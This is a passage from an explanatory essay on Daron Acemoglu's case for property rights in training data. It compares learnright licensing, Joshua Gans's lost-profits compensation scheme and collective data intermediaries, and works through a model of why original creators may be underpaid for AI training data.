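The tools that Acemoglu and colleagues favour also depend on employees' expertise. Among the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, an "Automator" gives step-by-step instructions to people with no certificate, while an "Assistant" helps qualified technicians diagnose faults and suggests tests. The Assistant learns partly from a vast set of cases that experienced technicians have handled. The Automator would presumably need similar records. A ban on training AI with employees' work would therefore stop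 both systems, and a fee would make both more expensive. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is, which would make it hard to write a law that favours one system over the other.

Employees might do better by negotiating over what a company may build with their records. The paper separately recommends strengthening "worker voice", including a role for unions and limits on intrusive monitoring. Combining this with the proposal on expertise theft would give workers something to bargain over and an organisation to bargain for them, much as screenwriters had with the Writers Guild in 2023.

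### Data that nobody has recorded yet

In interviews in 2026, Acemoglu talked more about data that nobody has recorded yet than about works that companies had already copied. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), a February episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he said that electricians cannot rely on ChatGPT, partly because nobody trained it on how the best electricians handle difficult faults. The standard is even higher in medicine, where one dangerous answer in a thousand would be too many. He said the missing data "won't exist unless we have property rights in data" and proper data markets.

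Acemoglu repeated the point to Stewart after Autor's remarks on enclosure, adding that today's "data extraction economy" has the opposite effect. He had made the same argument to the Senate in 2023, with less emphasis on reliability.

"Won't exist" is too strong, because AI companies already hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check training examples, and ordinary contracts are enough for that. A property right would matter more if a buyer's competitors obtained the same records without paying, or if an employer already held the records and the employees had no contract that mentioned AI. The argument also assumes that developers will keep needing human experts. Acemoglu and his colleagues believe that machines able to exceed all human capabilities are a long way off. If they are wrong, the market for an electrician's records could be short-lived.

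Acemoglu connects data collection with his older work on institutions, which contrasts "inclusive" institutions, which let many people take part in the economy, with "extractive" ones, which concentrate power and take value from everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu places the largest AI companies in the extractive group, partly because their business depends on taking data and attention. This political judgement does not depend on whether a court calls the copying fair use.

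Data ownership seems to be less prominent in his 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, which argues that liberal democracy lost support when it stopped delivering shared prosperity. Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026) lists the book's main economic proposals: AI tools that make workers more effective, different taxes on capital gains and wages, limits on the dominance of big technology companies, a stronger voice for workers, and a better safety net. Neither that list nor ProMarket's review of the book mentions payment for training data.

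In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator should decide which AI tools are good for workers (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler, 2026). Acemoglu said no. He wanted to change what technology companies aim for, with public policy in a supporting role. Property rights in data would suit that preference, since they change what companies pay without requiring an official to approve each product.

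Cowen also argued that cheap open models would keep any one company from capturing the gains from AI. Acemoglu gave this perhaps a 30 percent chance, a number he admitted making up. Competitors might copy the leading models so easily that the profits would go to chipmakers or to companies that build applications. Creators entitled to payment only from model developers would then depend on the part of the industry with the least money.

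## Rival ways to pay creators and objections to Acemoglu's case (2025 to December 2026)

Acemoglu wants data rights to give creators control over how companies use their work, payment for it, and a reason to produce good data in future. Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published in July 2026, includes a market for high-quality expert data among his four policies.

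Acemoglu has not designed the law or the payment system, but other academics have. One group would require AI companies to buy a licence called a learnright. Joshua Gans would let them train freely and compensate the creators they harm. A third proposal would have a data intermediary bargain for all creators.

| | Control | Payment | Incentive to produce good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Creators who register can refuse | Negotiated licence fees | Covers new works, but not employees' know-how |
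| Gans's scheme | Little or none | Lost profits, above a threshold | Restores the incentive that existed before AI |
| Data intermediary | Mostly with the intermediary | Negotiated together, divided by contribution | Strongest for original work |

### Learnright licensing

Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, proposed the learnright in 2023. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) sets out the legal case. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright,’* Malone and Pasquale (2026) argue that copyright lets people learn freely from a work only because human learning is limited, a point close to Judge Chhabria's in *Kadrey v. Meta*. They would add the learnright to copyright law as a seventh exclusive right, so that a company needs a licence before it trains on a protected work. Congress would have to word the statute carefully, because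 the existing exclusive rights are all subject to fair use and companies could raise the same defence against the new one.

A novelist who wanted protection would register her book. Her literary agent or a specialised broker would then negotiate with AI companies, or she could join a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties from radio stations and venues for songwriters and publishers. Companies would document all their training sources for auditors, who would check only what went into a model and not try to trace its answers back to particular books. Malone and Pasquale also want rewards for employees who report unlicensed training, and penalties well above the licence fee.

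Supporters of "learnrights" argue that unpaid training will leave people with less reason to create the works that future models need. Eastwood, in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, also reports the argument that American AI companies were inconsistent when they accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of stealing from them, because they had themselves used other people's work without paying.

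Learnright comes closest to the control Acemoglu wants, but only for people who register. Malone and Pasquale consider this an advantage, since it keeps out material whose creators don't think it worth registering. The registration requirement would also exclude most of the people with family photographs whom Acemoglu and Johnson hoped to bring into data unions. And because the right belongs to copyright holders, it wouldn't help a mechanic whose employer records her repairs.

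The price is another weak point. Malone and Pasquale would let supply and demand set it, but authors would then get little unless they bargained together, as in a data union. Malone and Pasquale also say that start-ups would pay proportionally less than Google or OpenAI. A clearinghouse could set prices this way, but competing brokers would have no particular reason to.

### Gans's "Permission to Learn"

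Gans thinks asking permission makes sense only for small AI models. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, he explains that a company training on a modest collection can identify the owners and negotiate with them. A large model uses so much material that each piece has little value on its own, and nobody can tell in advance whose sales the model will damage. In his formal model, copyright protection is better for society than none when AI models are small. For large models, it depends on how much harm creators suffer and how much the content improves the AI. In both the essay and the formal model, he prefers a third arrangement, in which companies pay after using the material.

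He developed the idea in "Permission to Learn", an essay published in the Network Law Review on 28 October 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, AI companies could train on whatever they liked, and creators could not refuse. Once a model was in use, a creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover lost profits, the difference between what she would have earned if the AI had never existed and what she actually earns. Courts could no longer award fixed sums per work for training copies.

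Suppose an illustrator would have earned $60,000 this year without AI but earns $45,000. If the threshold were $10,000, she could claim the full $15,000, while a colleague who had lost $9,000 would get nothing. But if the illustrator needed a $20,000 expert report to prove her loss, she would not claim either. Brinsa's main objection is that creators would have to finance their own compensation. Gans concedes that claims are expensive and that smaller creators may struggle to collect. A court would also have to decide how to divide liability for the $15,000 among several competing AI companies.

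The scheme pays for harm, so it would reward different people than a licence would. A biographer whose book was very useful in training but still sells as well as before would receive nothing. An electrician who had never sold records of his repairs would have no profits to lose, so the scheme would give him no new reason to make them. Gans says his mechanism would restore creators' incentives to what they were without AI, but Acemoglu wants people to produce data that did not exist before AI, which requires rewarding them for how useful their data is to AI.

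Creators also lose control of their work under Gans's scheme, though he suggests that an opt-out might protect those who object on moral grounds. In return, the scheme avoids millions of negotiations and charges nothing for harmless uses.

Brinsa also points to a political risk. The compensation would need an act of Congress, but a court could declare training fair use without one. Gans has submitted a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, and the company has cited it in support of fair use. If the court agreed and Congress did nothing, creators would lose their claim over training and get no compensation in return.

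### Why original work may be underpaid

In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) doubted that creators would do their best work even if they owned it and negotiating cost nothing. Their January draft applied the data externality from *Too Much Data* to creative work and attributed low prices to the resemblance between works in the same field. A July version, with Yan Dai as lead author, instead attributes them to the AI company's market power (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026). In that version, resemblance determines which creators bear most of the shortfall in pay but does not create it.

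In their model, one AI company wants to find *X*, the best answer to a user's question. Each creator's work is an imperfect attempt at it:

$$s_i = X + \varepsilon_i + \beta_i\eta$$

Here ε<sub>i</sub> is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort. η is an error many creators share, such as a common prejudice or a worn-out plot, and β<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly a creator shares it. The company combines the works into one estimate and earns revenue equal to the estimate's precision, which is one divided by its average squared error. Effort *h* costs the creator *ch*²/2.

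If the AI company may take everything for free, creators earn nothing for their effort, so they make no effort. The result is this extreme because the company is the creators' only customer in the model. A real novelist also has readers, so free training would weaken her incentive to write only to the extent that it reduced her sales or licence fees.

Under strong property rights the company must pay, but it chooses the price. If *c* is 1 and a writer has no share in the common error and adds 1 to the model's precision with each unit of effort, the best effort for society is 1, where the cost of another unit equals its benefit. But the company has to raise the price of every unit to get more effort, so *h* units cost it *h*². Its profit, *h* − *h*², is highest at half a unit, so it offers a price that gets only half the ideal effort.

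Adding 100 imitators who all share an error with a variance of 1 can raise the model's precision by at most 1, however hard they work, because their effort cannot remove the shared error.

| | Original writer | Each of 100 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort for society | 1 | 0.04 |
| Effort the company pays for | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Share of the best effort | 50% | 76% |
| Price per unit of effort | 0.5 | 0.03 |

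These figures come from applying the paper's formulas to made-up numbers. The company still pays the original writer about 16 times as much per unit as it pays imitators, yet her effort falls much further below the ideal than theirs. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. The company gains a lot by reducing the large amount it would otherwise spend on her, but very little by paying less to imitators, whose ideal effort is low anyway. In a market of only imitators, their effort approaches 79 percent of the ideal as their number grows.

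Acemoglu's theory in *Too Much Data* concerns information that people already have and may sell too cheaply. Dai and colleagues instead study works that someone has to make, and find that the data externality alone does not explain why creators make too little. Collective bargaining remains a sensible remedy, but mainly because it counters a powerful buyer. If many AI companies competed for the same books, much of the problem might disappear without a union.

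### The curse of precision and the data intermediary

Dai and colleagues then model how the market changes over time. As AI models improve, ordinary creators rely on them more and their works become more alike, so the next model learns less from each additional work. The company buys in bulk and cannot tell original work from imitation, so it pays the same price for both.

If there are nine imitators for every original creator and the imitators' work has become almost worthless, an average unit of effort is worth only 0.1 to the company. The company will pay no more than that, even though an original creator's effort is worth 1. Original creators may then leave for better-paid work, and the company cannot replace them with more imitation. In one numerical case, unlimited imitative work would give a precision of 1 if creators did not use AI, but only 0.5 if they relied on a model and their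 shared error grew with its precision. Dai and colleagues use the term "curse of precision" for the way a good model worsens the supply of data for later models.

Researchers had already described "model collapse", in which a model deteriorates after training on AI output. Here the decline happens even though people keep supplying new work. The decline depends on the single price, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the company could pay them separately. Companies that hire doctors to write training examples already pay this way. The curse is therefore a greater danger for bulk purchases of web text than for the expert records that interest Acemoglu most.

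They propose an intermediary that represents the creators together. It could raise the price to 1 per unit, so that the original writer makes the full effort, but then the company would pay out everything the work was worth and have no reason to take part. The contract therefore combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. In the example, full effort produces something worth 1 at a cost of 0.5. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, no other options and no running costs, the company pays 0.75 in all. The writer gains 0.25 after her costs, twice as much as before, and the company gains 0.25, as before.

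The intermediary divides the creators' share according to how much each adds to the joint gain. It therefore has to know how original each creator is, which Dai and colleagues admit would be difficult to find out. They suggest that a regulated body might do the job. It would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, and they leave open whether creators would have to join. If joining were compulsory, a novelist who objected to AI training on principle might have less control than under learnright.

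The model also partly answers Gans's criticism of *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Gans took the paper's section on "expertise theft" to mean stronger copyright enforcement, which leaves out the employees whose know-how Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want to protect. He also complained that none of the paper's policies had an obvious link to a market failure that biases the kind of AI companies build. The model does include a market failure, an underpaying monopoly buyer, but this leads to too little original work rather than too much automation, so his criticism about the kind of AI companies build still stands.

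Gans also compared the spread of expertise through AI to universal education, which made literacy more common and so less lucrative for the few who already had it. By that comparison, an illustrator's loss of income is not in itself a reason to intervene. Yet his own scheme would compensate her, because she might stop drawing if she could not expect to earn a living.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

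In June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised A.B. 412 on Techdirt. The California bill would require AI developers to identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin considers compliance practically impossible because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works, and software companies can register code without showing it to the public. He expects attempts to comply to entrench the largest AI companies, since Google can pay lawyers and licence fees that would ruin a start-up.

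Much of that burden comes from searching for owners. A learnright registry could require owners to deposit a machine-readable copy of each work, so a start-up could check its data automatically and buy one licence from a clearinghouse. Fees based on revenue would also cost a new company little at first. But if the law applied only to future training, established companies would keep models they had built on free material while newcomers paid. To prevent this, the law would have to require fees for existing models too, which their owners would resist fiercely.

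At an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026, Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, said it was "technically impossible" to license every piece of content needed to train models in Australia. The Australian start-up Trellis Data argued that the country could build competitive models without weakening copyright. Neely (2026), in *Technically impossible*, suggests that both may be right, because a narrow commercial model needs far less material than a general one. The tools Acemoglu prefers, for electricians and other skilled workers, are narrow, so licensing might suit them better than general chatbots.

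### How much would creators receive?

Nobody can say exactly what one book contributes to a model. Removing it and measuring the difference gives a misleading answer when works overlap. If two newspapers carry the same report and either one alone would be worth $100 to a developer, removing one changes nothing, so each appears to be worth zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a work adds over every order in which the developer could have acquired the collection. Each newspaper adds $100 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each is worth $50. Dai and colleagues cite several ways of estimating it for training data. For millions of books the estimates would be rough, because nobody can retrain a large model on every combination of books.

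A payment system can work with rough estimates. Anthropic's settlement with authors in *Bartz* paid about the same for every work, and Malone and Pasquale leave prices to negotiation. But a flat rate pays someone who publishes ten hasty novels ten times as much as someone who spends the same years writing a single good one. It therefore pays creators, as Acemoglu wants, but works against his aim of better data. Gans would measure lost profits instead of what a work contributed, though he says this is "probably not perfectly" possible.

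The payments might also be tiny. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). As an illustration, and not anyone's proposal, suppose a tenth of that went to the people who created the training data.

| Who shares the $5 billion | Payment per person each year |
|---|---|
| A billion people | $5 |
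| A million creators | $5,000 |

Five dollars would not compensate anyone for much, and sending it might use up much of the money. Five thousand could matter to a translator or a photographer, especially if other AI companies paid as well. The objection is therefore strong against paying everyone who has ever posted online and much weaker against paying professionals. Acemoglu has argued for paying both groups. He could reply that people who post family photographs need a say in how the photographs are used more than they need money, but in that case payment is a poor way to recruit them into data unions.

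### Who would keep the money?

Creators often sign their rights over to a publisher, record label or picture agency. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow therefore warns them not to cheer when such companies sue. Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025) quotes his rule that "things that are good for your boss are rarely what's good for you". He believes the picture agency Getty Images wants to be paid for training and would then use AI models to put photographers out of work.

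Learnright is open to this objection because it gives the new right to whoever holds the copyright. A publisher could add a clause to its standard contract that takes the learnright too, and a first-time novelist would lack the bargaining power to refuse.

The law can prevent some of this by deciding who gets paid. When American digital radio services play a recording under the statutory licence, half of the royalty goes to the performers, even if a record label owns the recording. SoundExchange, one of the intermediaries that Dai and colleagues cite as a precedent, distributes the money. Congress could reserve a similar share of AI licence fees for authors and photographers. Stopping publishers from cutting advances to make up the difference would be harder, so creators would still need a union or guild to bargain over the rest of the contract. Acemoglu's emphasis on collective organisation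 is therefore a better answer to Doctorow than his call for property rights.

### Would paying creators slow AI down?

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that the easier a rule makes access to training data, the less data owners receive directly. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, published the paper, and Meta, which would benefit from easier access, paid for the research. Biga warns that countries with strict rules may never develop models suited to their own languages and cultures. He recommends the European Union's opt-out, provided that owners state their objections in a standard machine-readable form, though he accepts that this would bring smaller economic gains than unrestricted access. He points out that copyright would still apply to a model's output, so creators could sue over close copies even where training was free.

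Biga is largely right about books that already exist. Paying for them takes money from AI companies or their customers and cannot improve the books. The trade-off is less clear for books that nobody has written yet. In the example of the original writer, collective bargaining achieved what an opt-out alone cannot, doubling both her gain and what her work added to the model's precision while leaving the company's profit unchanged.

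Some evidence suggests that AI can already reduce the supply of material it learns from. Dai and colleagues cite several studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT and similar models appeared. They also cite a field experiment in which Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that Google's AI-written summaries divert readers from the publishers whose pages they summarise.

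Neither finding shows that paying for training data would solve the problem. Programmers answered questions on Stack Overflow without pay, and many people now ask a chatbot instead. A licence fee would not bring their questions back to the site, though it might pay someone to write the answers that future models need. A publisher that lost readers to Google's summaries would need licence fees to replace its lost advertising and subscription revenue, and that revenue could be far more than its articles were worth as training data.
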